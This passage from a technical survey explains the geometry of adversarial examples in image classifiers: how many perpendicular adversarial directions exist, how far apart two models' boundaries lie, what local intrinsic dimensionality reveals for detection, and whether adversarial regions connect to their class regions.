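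It would also explain why random points in the span transfer better than the directions that define it. Only 15% of the convolutional network's directions fooled the target, but 63% of the random points did. A random point mixes several directions and lies much closer to the gradient than any one of them. At full length it therefore goes farther past the first boundary and is more likely to cross a second one that is somewhat farther away.

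If the boundary were flat, positive mixtures of successful perturbations should always succeed. On the convolutional source only 80% do, which suggests that the correct label returns in places between the adversarial directions. The fully connected networks have almost no such gaps.

### Reading the count as a distance

Behind a flat boundary at distance r, a perturbation of length ε crosses if its alignment with the perpendicular to the boundary is at least r/ε. The lemma then gives a count of

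k = (ε/r)²,

rounded down and limited to d. The loss has dropped out of the formula, since γ/‖g‖ was only an estimate of r. The pair of perpendicular perturbations in the earlier slice example, each √2 times as long as the shortest, is the case k = 2.

If the boundaries are flat, the fully connected network's count of 44 at a budget of 5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.75 to the boundary, and the convolutional network's count of 15 corresponds to about 1.28. The two networks could therefore have boundaries of the same shape, with the convolutional one 1.7 times farther away. At a budget of 2.5, these boundaries would give about 11 and 4 directions. At a budget of 21, the fully connected network would have all 784 possible directions.

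The number of perpendicular adversarial directions depends on the size of the perturbation budget relative to the boundary distance at least as much as on shape. The gradient-aligned method would find 44 directions even in a linear classifier if its boundary were near enough. Dohmatob and colleagues use a very different notion of dimension. They consider the span of a model's gradients at all the images of a class. For a linear classifier, that span has one dimension, because the gradient points the same way everywhere.

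The count is still some evidence that the adversarial region is wide. With r = 0.75 and ε = 5, each perturbation ends about 4.9 sideways from the nearest point of the boundary, and any two end points are 7.1 apart. A small pocket around the nearest adversarial example could not contain them all. Either the region is wide, or pockets are so common that each of the 44 prescribed points lands in one.

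Learning more about shape requires a separate measurement of r. Line scans in the same paper give an average of 1.64 along the gradient for a fully connected network. A flat boundary at 1.64 would allow only nine directions at budget 5, but the reported number is 44.

Averaging could explain the gap. The count depends on the inverse square of the distance, so a few nearby boundaries dominate the average count. If half the images had a boundary at 0.54 and the other half at 2.74, the average distance would be 1.64 and the average count would be 44. A boundary that curves gently towards the image would also explain the gap. If the nearest point is 1.64 away, a radius of curvature of about 14 would bring the boundary close enough at the sides for 44 directions to reach it. A third possibility is that the nearest boundary is not in the direction of the gradient, in which case 1.64 overstates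 the distance to it. Deciding between these explanations would require the count and the distance for each image.

### Searching for one direction at a time

A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear only within a region of input space where no unit switches on or off. Osbert Bastani and colleagues had proposed an attack that searches only the region containing the image, by solving a linear program. For the fully connected architecture with a budget of 5, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues report that this program had a solution for 0% of the tested digits, while a gradient step always succeeded. The wrong labels therefore start outside the region that contains the image. The gradient gives only a first-order approximation of the network, but it remains a good guide across many regions.

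Paiton and colleagues used a greedy search rather than the gradient-aligned method. They first looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest such perturbation perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. An optimiser searched for each perturbation within the valid pixel range, so the distances it found are upper bounds on the shortest ones. They searched for 50 directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, on two residual networks.

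If there were only one flat boundary, the greedy search would stop after a single direction. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so any direction perpendicular to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around an image, one for each wrong class, so the search could find at most nine directions if we ignore pixel limits. Finding fifty directions is therefore evidence that the boundaries curve, while the gradient-aligned count alone is never evidence of this.

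The distances grew slowly, with most of the increase in the first few directions. Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary as only marginally farther away throughout a large subspace than at its nearest point. In an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction. By the lemma, if 50 perpendicular perturbations all cross the same flat boundary, at least one must be seven or more times as long as the shortest possible. If the distances grow much more slowly than this, the image has boundaries near it on several sides.

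They also drew 100 random directions in each subspace, using normally distributed weights of both signs, and searched along each for the boundary. The distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly from one axis to the next, but occasionally it was much larger between axes.

This test is stricter than the MNIST one because it covers the whole subspace and not just a cone, but the researchers reported only the boundary points that were valid images. Any direction in which the label never changes within the valid range would therefore be left out. For the ordinarily trained network, the reported points covered as few as 40% of the sampled directions in some subspaces. A single flat boundary would lie ahead in half of all directions, so 40% does not rule one out. For the adversarially trained network, the figure was at least 60%, which is too high for a single flat boundary, so boundaries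 must lie on more than one side of the image.

### How far apart two models' boundaries lie

If two networks put their boundaries in nearly the same place, a perturbation that goes a little past one will usually cross the other. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tested this by moving each test image along a straight line until the first model changed its label, doing the same for the second model, and taking the difference between the two distances. They used three lines per image:

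- The adversarial line leads to an adversarial example made for the first model.
- The legitimate line leads to the nearest test image of another class.
- The random line leads to a point drawn uniformly from the input space. They redrew this point, up to 100 times, until the first model gave it a different label from the original image.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected network on MNIST. The boundary was nearest along the adversarial line, farther away along the legitimate line, and farthest along the random line. For most pairs of models and most lines, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary.

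For a pair of neural networks, the average gap between their boundaries along the adversarial line was 0.32, while the distance to the first boundary was 1.64. An attacker who goes about 20% farther than necessary to fool the first network will therefore typically fool both. When the second network had undergone adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still well short of 1.64. The researchers concluded that adversarial training barely moves the boundary and protects a model mainly by making its gradients less useful to attackers.

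The support vector machine was an exception, with considerably larger gaps along the adversarial line when it was the source. The researchers attributed this to their implementation, which trains one classifier per class against all the others and so produces a slightly different attack.

The researchers repeated the measurements on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors. DREBIN represents each app as a list of features, each present or absent, and attacks on it normally round every feature to 0 or 1. The researchers skipped the rounding when they measured distances because it would have made the steps along the line too coarse. Their observations about MNIST also held for DREBIN. But most points along these lines have fractional features, so they don't describe any possible app, and the malware result is more about the models' formulas than about programs an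 attacker could write.

The abstract describes the boundaries as close "in arbitrary directions", but the evidence comes from only three lines per image, and two of them end at points chosen because the first model labels them differently. The evidence also covers only the first crossing on each line, so two models could agree there and disagree farther along.

The gap between the two boundaries helps explain why only 25 of the 44 directions transferred. If the source's boundary is flat, the method adds directions until each barely reaches it. With 44 directions at budget 5, they would overshoot it by less than 0.01, far less than the average gap of 0.32. If the target's boundary is parallel to the source's, either all the directions cross it or none do, depending on which boundary is nearer to the image. For two equally good networks, these outcomes should be about equally likely, so about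 half the directions should transfer on average. The observed share was 56%.

For the convolutional pair, only 15% of the directions transferred. If the two networks' boundaries were parallel, the share could be this low only if the target's boundary were usually farther away than the first network's. It is at least as likely that the boundaries are oriented differently, so that a direction 75° from the first network's gradient often doesn't help against the second.

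### Counting with a max-norm budget

The L2 construction does not work for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. The transfer study left that case open, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* solved it. Under this max-norm limit, the best single perturbation follows the signs of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method, so the aim is to find perpendicular patterns of pluses and minuses that match those signs as closely as possible.

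A simple way to get k perpendicular perturbations is to cut the image into k blocks and have each perturbation change only one block. The perturbations are perpendicular because no two change the same pixel. But each has only 1/k of the full effect, while a bound like that of the L2 lemma allows 1/√k. With 100 directions, each perturbation has a tenth of the effect that such a bound allows.

The better construction uses regular Hadamard matrices. These are square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular and every row adds up to √k. The smallest useful one has four rows:

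- +1, +1, +1, −1
- +1, +1, −1, +1
- +1, −1, +1, +1
- −1, +1, +1, +1

The method makes each perturbation by repeating a row across the whole image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the signs of the gradient. Each of the four perturbations moves three-quarters of the pixels the right way and one-quarter the wrong way, so its net effect is about half that of the fast gradient sign method. If all pixels mattered equally, this would meet the 1/√k bound exactly. Since they don't, the method first shuffles the pixels at random, so that the 1/√k holds on average.

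Regular Hadamard matrices exist only for certain sizes, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues used those with 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100 rows. With 100 directions, each perturbation moves 55% of the pixels the right way and 45% the wrong way. It looks almost like random noise, but it has a tenth of the effect of moving every pixel the right way. A random pattern of signs on an ImageNet photograph would typically have less than a hundredth of that effect.

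On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, about 30% of the photographs had more than 50 perpendicular adversarial directions. The search stopped at 100, so the largest counts could be higher. As before, the count near a flat boundary is the square of the ratio of the budget to the boundary distance, with both now measured in the max norm. More than 50 directions therefore means that the nearest error is within about a seventh of the budget. For a budget of 16 grey levels, which the paper uses in its ImageNet attacks, that would be a little over two levels per pixel. This is strikingly close, but a boundary that close would produce dozens of such directions even without any unusual geometry.

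### What adversarial training does to the count

For an adversarially trained version of Inception v3, the counts formed two peaks, one at low values and one at high values. If training had pushed the decision boundary back by a similar factor for every photograph, the whole distribution should have shifted towards lower counts without splitting.

The low hump may be partly due to the training method. This kind of adversarial training uses examples made with a single gradient step. The network can learn to resist them either by moving its decision boundary away from the inputs or by changing its gradient so that a single step no longer produces an effective attack. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient less useful to attackers but leaves the boundary mostly where it was.

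Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues present strong evidence of masking in this network. It misclassified 22.0% of clean photographs. A single gradient step with a budget of 16 levels raised its error rate only to 26.8%, but a step computed on a different network, Inception v4, raised it to 36.5%. An attack that first takes a small random step, then uses the rest of the budget for a gradient step from there, raised it to 64.3%.

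Plots of the loss around single images show it rising steeply along the network's own gradient close to the image, then levelling off a little farther away. Following another network's gradient, however, leads to a wrong label. A method that takes its directions from the gradient at the image will therefore find few adversarial directions around such an image, even if many exist.

A low count after adversarial training can therefore result from a distant boundary or a misleading gradient. Paiton and colleagues' greedy search is less prone to misleading gradients because it recomputes the gradient as it goes. In their adversarially trained network, the boundaries were farther away, and the perturbations became visible from about the 20th direction. Most of the directions they sampled still reached a boundary within the valid pixel range.

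## Estimating dimension from distances to neighbours

Researchers have also tried to measure dimension from the distribution of distances between a point and its neighbours, without following gradients or testing labels. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to adversarial examples. The method measures a different quantity from the number of perpendicular adversarial directions, despite the word "subspaces" in the title.

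### How fast a neighbourhood fills up

If data points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in a solid block it grows eightfold. In m dimensions the number of neighbours within distance r grows as r^m, so the rate of growth gives m.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) extends this idea to unevenly spread data. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the point of interest. The dimension at distance r is

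r · F′(r) / F(r),

which is roughly the percentage growth in F when r grows by 1%. The LID is the limit of this quantity as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) is proportional to r^m, the formula gives exactly m, but in general the LID need not be a whole number.

Since nobody knows F for real images, researchers estimate the LID from the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

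−(mean of log(rᵢ/r_k))⁻¹.

For example, suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whose natural logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their mean is −0.59, so the estimate is 1.7. If the distances are 3.2, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the mean is −0.10 and the estimate is 9.8. Neighbours at nearly equal distances suggest a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface.

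The distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 are measured from the end of a row of evenly spaced points, so the true dimension is 1. Four neighbours are too few for an accurate estimate. The last logarithm is always zero, so some papers leave it out and average over k − 1 neighbours, which lowers the estimate to 1.3. With 20 neighbours, the two versions differ by only 5%.

### Why a higher dimension should help an attacker

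*The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studies classifiers that give an input the label of its nearest training example. It shows that, in expectation, less noise is needed to make an input's k-th nearest neighbour its nearest one as the LID rises. If that neighbour has a different label, the classifier's answer changes.

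This follows from the growth law. If the number of points within distance r grows as r^ℓ, where ℓ is the LID, the distance to the k-th neighbour is proportional to k^(1/ℓ). The 100th neighbour is ten times as far away as the nearest when ℓ is 2, but only 1.1 times as far when ℓ is 50. To move the k-th neighbour into first place, an attacker must push it straight towards the input by a fraction

1 − (1/k)^(1/ℓ)

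of the distance between them. For the 100th neighbour, this is 90% when ℓ is 2, 37% when ℓ is 10 and 9% when ℓ is 50.

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, restated the theory for search engines that return the items most similar to a query. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (Furon, 2020) lists the theory's assumptions: the distances from the query to the data points are independent draws from one distribution, F behaves like r^ℓ close to zero, and the dataset grows without limit while the ranks stay fixed.

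Furon also showed that the perturbation size needed to succeed is random, correcting a theorem in the 2020 paper that said any perturbation larger than the formula's value was certain to succeed. Under Furon's distribution, a perturbation of exactly the formula's size succeeds about 37% of the time for the 100th neighbour. Measurements on six large datasets matched the distribution closely. The estimated LID was often above 30 for neural-network features of ImageNet and CIFAR images, and often below 5 for three of the other datasets.

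The theory does not cover neural networks that classify by computed scores. It also concerns the LID around an input before the attack, so it does not predict that an adversarial example will have a higher LID than the original input. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, complain more generally that researchers rarely test the assumptions of theories that attribute vulnerability to high-dimensional geometry.

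### Clean, noisy and adversarial images compared

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a higher LID for a different reason. They assumed that natural images lie on low-dimensional surfaces in the input space. An attacker who can change every pixel will usually push an image slightly off its surface. The image's nearest neighbours may then come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one surface does.

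They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and attacked correctly classified test images with the single-step fast gradient method, the Carlini–Wagner attack and three others:

- BIM-a takes repeated steps and stops at the first misclassification.
- BIM-b takes 50 steps, even after the label has changed.
- JSMA repeatedly changes the two most influential pixels.

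For each adversarial image they also made a noisy copy of the original, with random changes of the same size. They fed the images through the network and recorded the activations at every layer, from the input pixels to the softmax probabilities, which gave 26 sets of activations for the CIFAR-10 network. At each layer they estimated the LID of every clean, noisy and adversarial image from its nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 clean images. They used 20 neighbours for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN.

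In a small illustration, the estimated dimension was 4.36 for an adversarial point and 1.53 for a normal one, although both had the same average distance to their neighbours. For images, Ma and colleagues plotted the estimates only after rescaling them to between 0 and 1, so the typical dimensions are unknown. At the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, the estimates for Carlini–Wagner images were far higher than those for clean images. The estimates for noisy images were almost the same as those for clean ones, as one would expect if random noise of that length hardly moves an image towards the boundary.

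A logistic regression combined the estimates from all layers to detect adversarial images. The table shows its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen adversarial image above a randomly chosen clean or noisy one (50% for guessing).

| Images | Fast gradient | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
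| SVHN | 97.6% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 97.6% |

When Ma and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 detector only on fast gradient images, its AUC was still between 82% and 93% on the other four attacks. They concluded that the regions found by different attacks have similar dimensional properties. But the detector can learn any weighted combination of the layers' estimates, so a high AUC does not by itself show that the adversarial estimates are higher.

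On CIFAR-10, the estimates separated the Carlini–Wagner images from the other images only in the dense layers near the end of the network. The average perturbation had an L2 length of 0.37, whereas two photographs that differ by 0.2 in each of their 3,072 values are about 11 apart. A perturbation this small hardly changes the ratios between an image's distances to its neighbours in the input space.

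### Why this is not the dimension of the adversarial region

In the input space, the estimate depends only on the adversarial image and the clean images around it, so it would be the same whether the model misclassified a tiny ball around the adversarial image or half of the input space. In deeper layers, it also depends on the network's activations, but only for those same images. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tested the labels of other points near the adversarial image to obtain their figure of about 25 dimensions, but this method does not. The estimate therefore describes how data points are arranged around an adversarial example in the network's internal representation, and gives no direct information about the volume of the misclassified region. It also differs from the dimension that Salvatore and colleagues measured, which describes the variation among inputs that a model confidently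 assigns to one class.

A high estimate need not correspond to any real dimension. If the point at the end of the evenly spaced row is moved sideways, at right angles to the row, its estimate rises from 1.7 to 5.9 at a distance of 4 and to 17 at a distance of 8, even though the point and the row still lie in a single plane. This happens because all the neighbours are now at similar distances from the point. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, derived a lower bound on the LID of a perturbed point that tends to rise with the size of the perturbation. Their derivation uses distances between data points and does not involve a decision boundary.

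The softmax layer can also produce high estimates. Suppose a network gives every clean image a probability close to 100% for one of ten classes, and a batch of 100 contains ten images of each class. A clean image has about ten neighbours with almost the same output, and the rest are about 1.41 away. If the close ones are 0.01 away, the estimate from 20 neighbours is about 0.4. An adversarial image that has barely crossed a boundary has a probability of about 50% for each of two classes. The 20 clean images of those classes are all about 0.71 away, so the estimate is very large.

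If the attacker instead pushes the wrong class's probability close to 100%, the adversarial image has the same pattern of distances as a clean image of that class, and the estimate falls back to about 0.4. This suggests that the result could depend on where the attack stops, though that can't be the whole explanation, since the detector did very well on BIM-b, which usually goes far past the boundary.

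### Attack confidence and the source network

The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ, which specifies how far the wrong class's score must lead. Ma and colleagues used κ = 0. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, tried higher values on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They trained a new detector for each value of κ, using examples from the same attack at the same setting:

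| κ | MNIST, AUC | MNIST, detected | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 58.6% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 53.8% | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 36.8% | 83.2% | 43.2% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 31.5% | 82.9% | 43.3% |
| 40 | 81.9% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 40.4% |

The separation weakens as confidence rises, but does not disappear. A detector trained on a mixture of all five settings did worse, detecting only 45% of the CIFAR-10 examples with κ = 0, half as many as the detector trained on that setting alone. If all adversarial examples shared the same dimensional signature, training on a wider range of them should not have reduced detection this much.

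Detection also depended on the attack. Even at κ = 0, the detector caught only 43% of the CIFAR-10 examples from an elastic-net attack, which penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as their L2 length. It caught 65% when a different rule was used to select the final examples from the same attack.

Lu and colleagues also made Carlini–Wagner examples on one network and tested them on another. On MNIST at κ = 40, the second network classified only 5% of them correctly, and its detector caught 36%, compared with 49% of the examples made directly on that network. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because the second network still classified 84% of the images correctly at κ = 40, so most of them were not adversarial examples for that network. Its detector flagged 18% of the images.

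The measure also failed as a detector when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used high-confidence adversarial examples in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. It classified 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images, although the attack did not take the detector into account. Athalye and colleagues asked whether a large LID is a fundamental characteristic of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks, and the results of Lu and colleagues favour the latter.

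### Later uses of the estimate

One revision, multiLID, keeps the logarithm for each neighbour instead of averaging them. With ten neighbours and eight layers, a detector receives 80 numbers rather than 8, as *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) explains. The extra numbers preserve differences between close and distant neighbours, but they no longer estimate a single dimension. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies the LID to adversarial prompts and notes that the representation and neighbourhood chosen affect how well it separates them from clean prompts.

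In speech models, random noise can also raise the estimate. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) compared adversarial recordings with recordings that contained Gaussian noise, background babble or a second speaker. When the disturbance was strong, all of them had higher estimates than clean speech. When it was weak, the estimates for ordinary noise returned towards the clean values, while those for adversarial recordings stayed high in the early layers. The researchers looked for each recording's neighbours among recordings with the same kind of disturbance, whereas Ma and colleagues always used clean neighbours, so the two sets of estimates measure different things.

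Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, returned to measuring distances to clean neighbours, and tested models that match images with text. They tested two versions of CLIP on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO, with two attacks. In all eight combinations, the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours detected adversarial images better than the LID did. This suggests that much of the signal comes from how far adversarial images lie from clean ones, not from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

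Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tried attacks that took the detector into account. For one version of CLIP on Flickr30k, such an attack reduced the AUC of the LID detector from 99.4% to 31.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On COCO, the AUC under the same kind of attack was 83.8%. They consider the method robust overall, but the Flickr30k result shows that adversarial images can have dimension estimates that look more normal than those of clean images.

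Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, found the opposite difference when they estimated the dimension of the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. The dimension was lower for adversarial images than for clean ones. On CIFAR-10, their detector caught at least 92.7% of the images from each of five attacks, none of which was designed to evade it. However, the method as they describe it computes each gradient from the image's true label. A detector in use would not have that label, and if it did, it could find misclassified images by comparing the label with the network's prediction.

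## Whether the regions join up

Neither a count of adversarial directions nor an estimate of dimension shows whether an adversarial example lies in a region connected to the ordinary images that share its label. Suppose a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a dog "goose". The photograph may lie in an isolated region of inputs labelled "goose", surrounded by inputs labelled "dog", or in a long, narrow region that extends from the images of real geese. An isolated region could be large and a connected one very thin, so size alone doesn't show whether the regions are connected.

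Here, a set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside the set. This has little to do with volume. In a plane, the points more than one unit to the left or right of a vertical line form two half-planes of infinite area, but no path within the set joins them. A bridge a thousandth of a unit wide would connect them and add almost no area. Dimension doesn't determine whether a set is connected either, because this set is two-dimensional with or without the bridge.

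Most studies examine whether a class region is connected. A class region is the set of all inputs given a particular label, rightly or wrongly. The adversarial examples of a single image are a different set. They lie within a fixed distance of the image and may have any wrong label. They could form separate clusters even if every class region were connected, because the path between clusters might go well beyond that distance.

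Some networks cannot have disconnected class regions. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein prove this in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) for networks whose layers are never wider than the input, if the activation function is continuous, always increasing and takes every real value. Most image classifiers use rectified linear units, which don't meet these conditions because they output zero for all negative inputs. Whether the class regions of those classifiers are connected therefore has to be tested by experiment.

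### Searching for paths

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, searched for paths between inputs that CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled the same. Their algorithm first tries the midpoint between the two inputs. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm adds the smallest perturbation that gives it the shared label. It then samples points along the two straight segments joining the midpoint to the two inputs. If any sample has a different label, the algorithm repeats the procedure on each segment.

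They tried 1,000 pairs of each of these kinds:

- two validation photographs with the same predicted label
- a validation photograph and a photograph from another class that an attack had moved into the same class
- a validation photograph and a random image that an attack had moved into the same class

The algorithm found a path every time. The pairs with an attacked photograph test most directly whether adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets, since an example in such a pocket would have no path to a real member of its class. If the pairs were drawn independently, 1,000 successes imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of pairs are unconnected. Isolated pockets could still exist if they are rarer than that or if this attack doesn't reach them.

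A path that stays inside the region proves that its two ends lie in the same connected piece. It doesn't show how wide the passage is or whether any other pair of points is connected. The algorithm also checks labels only at samples along the path, so the path could cross a thin strip of another class between two samples. A failed search proves even less, because the algorithm may have missed a path. In one published example, the straight line between two images crosses four other class regions, but a bent path avoids them all.

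The step that repairs the midpoint is itself a targeted adversarial attack, so the search works only because inputs of almost any class lie close to almost any image. That closeness alone is not enough to produce a path, since the repaired points could all lie in separate regions, but the paths show that these points are connected.

A random point on the straight line between two validation photographs from the same region lay inside that region about 80% of the time. Random mixtures of five or more photographs usually fell outside it, so the regions, though connected, are not convex. Gu and Borovykh repeated the test for real images in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023), using a different method that treats the path as a chain of points held together by springs and pulls it towards low loss. For 25 pairs of same-class inputs to a CIFAR-10 network,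 a straight line stayed inside the class's region for 19 pairs, and a curved path did so for the other six.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues also computed the curvature of two networks' boundaries at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The curvature was close to zero in most directions and substantial in a few, which were largely the same from image to image. When they computed these directions from 100 training images, the boundary was also strongly curved along them at points near validation images.

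The 200 shared directions in which the decision boundary curves most make up 6.5% of the input space's dimensions. A random vector has about a quarter of its length in the subspace they span. Adversarial perturbations had 60 to 64% of their length there, and the difference between two random images only 9 to 10%. A straight line between two photographs therefore mostly avoids the directions in which the boundary bends and the network is sensitive. This helps explain why such lines so often stay in one class, although the same networks are easy to attack.

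On average, the boundary bent away from clean images and around adversarial ones, although one table in the paper reverses the signs given in the text. Using this asymmetry, the researchers correctly detected more than 95% of small adversarial perturbations on GoogLeNet at the best threshold. Detection became less accurate when they lengthened the perturbations, as one would expect if the bend is local to the point where the attack stops.

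### The view from an adversarial image

Path searches choose their own route. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) instead measured how far an image can move in many random, mutually perpendicular directions before its label changes, and which label comes next. Tabacof and Valle's noise had tested random directions only at set strengths. For MNIST, He and colleagues followed 784 directions both forwards and backwards, and for CIFAR-10 they followed 1,000 directions. They did this from clean images and from images made by these attacks:

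- the Carlini–Wagner attack at its lowest confidence, which stops just past the boundary
- their own attack, OptMargin, which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on the image and on 19 shifted copies of it
- the fast gradient sign method, with a max norm of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10

A small step in nearly every direction from the low-confidence images led back to the original class. As in Cao and Gong's experiment, a flat boundary could not produce this result, so the original class must surround these images on most sides.

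That result is compatible with the paths found in 2017, even though it looks like isolation. If, for example, the region were an endless cone with the adversarial image at its tip and sides 80° from its axis, it would be nearly as wide as a half-space. But in 784 dimensions, almost every random direction is within a few degrees of perpendicular to the axis, so fewer than one in a million point into the cone. All 1,568 measurements would almost certainly show the region ending at once, even though a single direction into the cone is enough for a path from the image to the rest of the class.

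The surroundings changed quickly as attacks went deeper. The table gives the average distortion, as a root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of images that Cao and Gong's majority vote, here over 100 random points near each image, still labelled correctly:

| Images | MNIST, distortion | MNIST, correct | CIFAR-10, distortion | CIFAR-10, correct | ImageNet, distortion | ImageNet, correct |
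|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 99% | – | 93% | – | 66% |
| Low-confidence | 0.073 | 95% | 0.0032 | 71% | 0.0005 | 64% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 0.0044 | 5% | 0.0010 | 16% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.219 | 16% | 0.031 | 16% | 0.031 | 22% |

On CIFAR-10, most random neighbours of an image perturbed by the weakest attack still have the correct label, but most have a wrong one when the perturbation is only 37% longer. The adversarial regions must therefore widen soon after the point where the weakest attack stops.

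Around low-confidence images, most directions led to a single class, usually the original one. Around OptMargin and fast gradient images, the mix of neighbouring classes was much closer to that around clean images, though boundaries were still nearer. A small neural network trained on the distances and neighbouring classes separated OptMargin images from clean ones with 90.4% accuracy on MNIST. For fast gradient images on ImageNet, a similar network was wrong about 40% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. He and colleagues used only 450 ImageNet photographs, so that result is preliminary, but it suggests that no single kind of surroundings is typical of adversarial examples.

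In 2026, Paiton and colleagues started from clean images and recorded which wrong classes lie in the nearest perpendicular directions. Adversarial training spread these classes more evenly for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Paiton and colleagues say that their results contradict the idea of isolated adversarial examples. A boundary that is near in many directions is evidence against tiny, rare pockets, but it does not show that the points beyond it belong to one connected region.

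### Arms, barriers and detours

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a direct search for arms of one class's region that reach towards images of other classes. The algorithm starts from a photograph of, say, a goose and moves towards a photograph of a dog. At every step it removes the part of the move that lies along the loss gradient, so that the network's confidence in "goose" hardly changes, and then makes a small correction to restore any confidence lost. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the algorithm ended on average within about two grey levels per pixel of the target photograph. The final image looks like the dog, but the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence.

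The straight line from the goose to this end point also stayed in the class, with an average confidence of 0.96. The same held for about 1,000 starting images with five targets each, so Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as star-like, with arms that reach towards images of every other class. Confidence is less uniform between the arms. In triangles with a goose at one corner and two such end points at the others, only about half of the sampled points had a confidence within 0.1 of the goose's.

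Ordinary targeted attacks gave a different result. The median confidence in the target class fell almost to zero partway along straight lines from 1,000 attacked images to real images of that class. Balasubramanian and colleagues present this result under the heading "Disconnected Nature of Standard Adversarial Attacks", but it shows only that straight lines between the images typically leave the region of high confidence.

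Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found ways around such barriers. They took the point with the highest loss on the line and moved it at right angles to the line until the loss was low. If the two new segments had barriers, they repeated the step. In every case they tried, this produced a path along which the network remained almost certain of the class, though paths to adversarial images needed more bends.

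They also used GoogLeNet to measure the highest loss along the straight line between two images, for 5,000 pairs of each of two kinds. When both were real images of the same class, the median was 1.79, which means that the probability of the class fell to about 17% at the worst point. When one was real and the other was an adversarial image classified the same way, the median was 5.99, or a probability of about 0.25%. Adversarial examples are therefore connected to their new class, but less directly than its real members are to one another.

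Vrabel and colleagues suspect that much of this connectedness comes from high-dimensional geometry rather than training. They found a path of four straight segments between two synthetic inputs to an untrained network, and they offer an explanation based on percolation theory, which studies when randomly placed cells form a continuous route. If the CIFAR-10 input space is divided into small cubes and 0.1% of them are coloured at random, nearly all the coloured cubes join into one cluster. This happens because each cube shares a face with 6,144 others, so a coloured cube touches about six other coloured cubes on average. Real networks do not label neighbouring cubes independently, so they present the general claim as a conjecture.

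If they are right, a path within one class is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, because a class scattered through the space in tiny cells could still be connected. The straightness of the paths in trained networks is better evidence. A long straight line through randomly coloured cubes would almost never stay in one colour, but 19 of the 25 lines that Gu and Borovykh tested stayed in one class.

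### Adversarial examples of the same image, and loops

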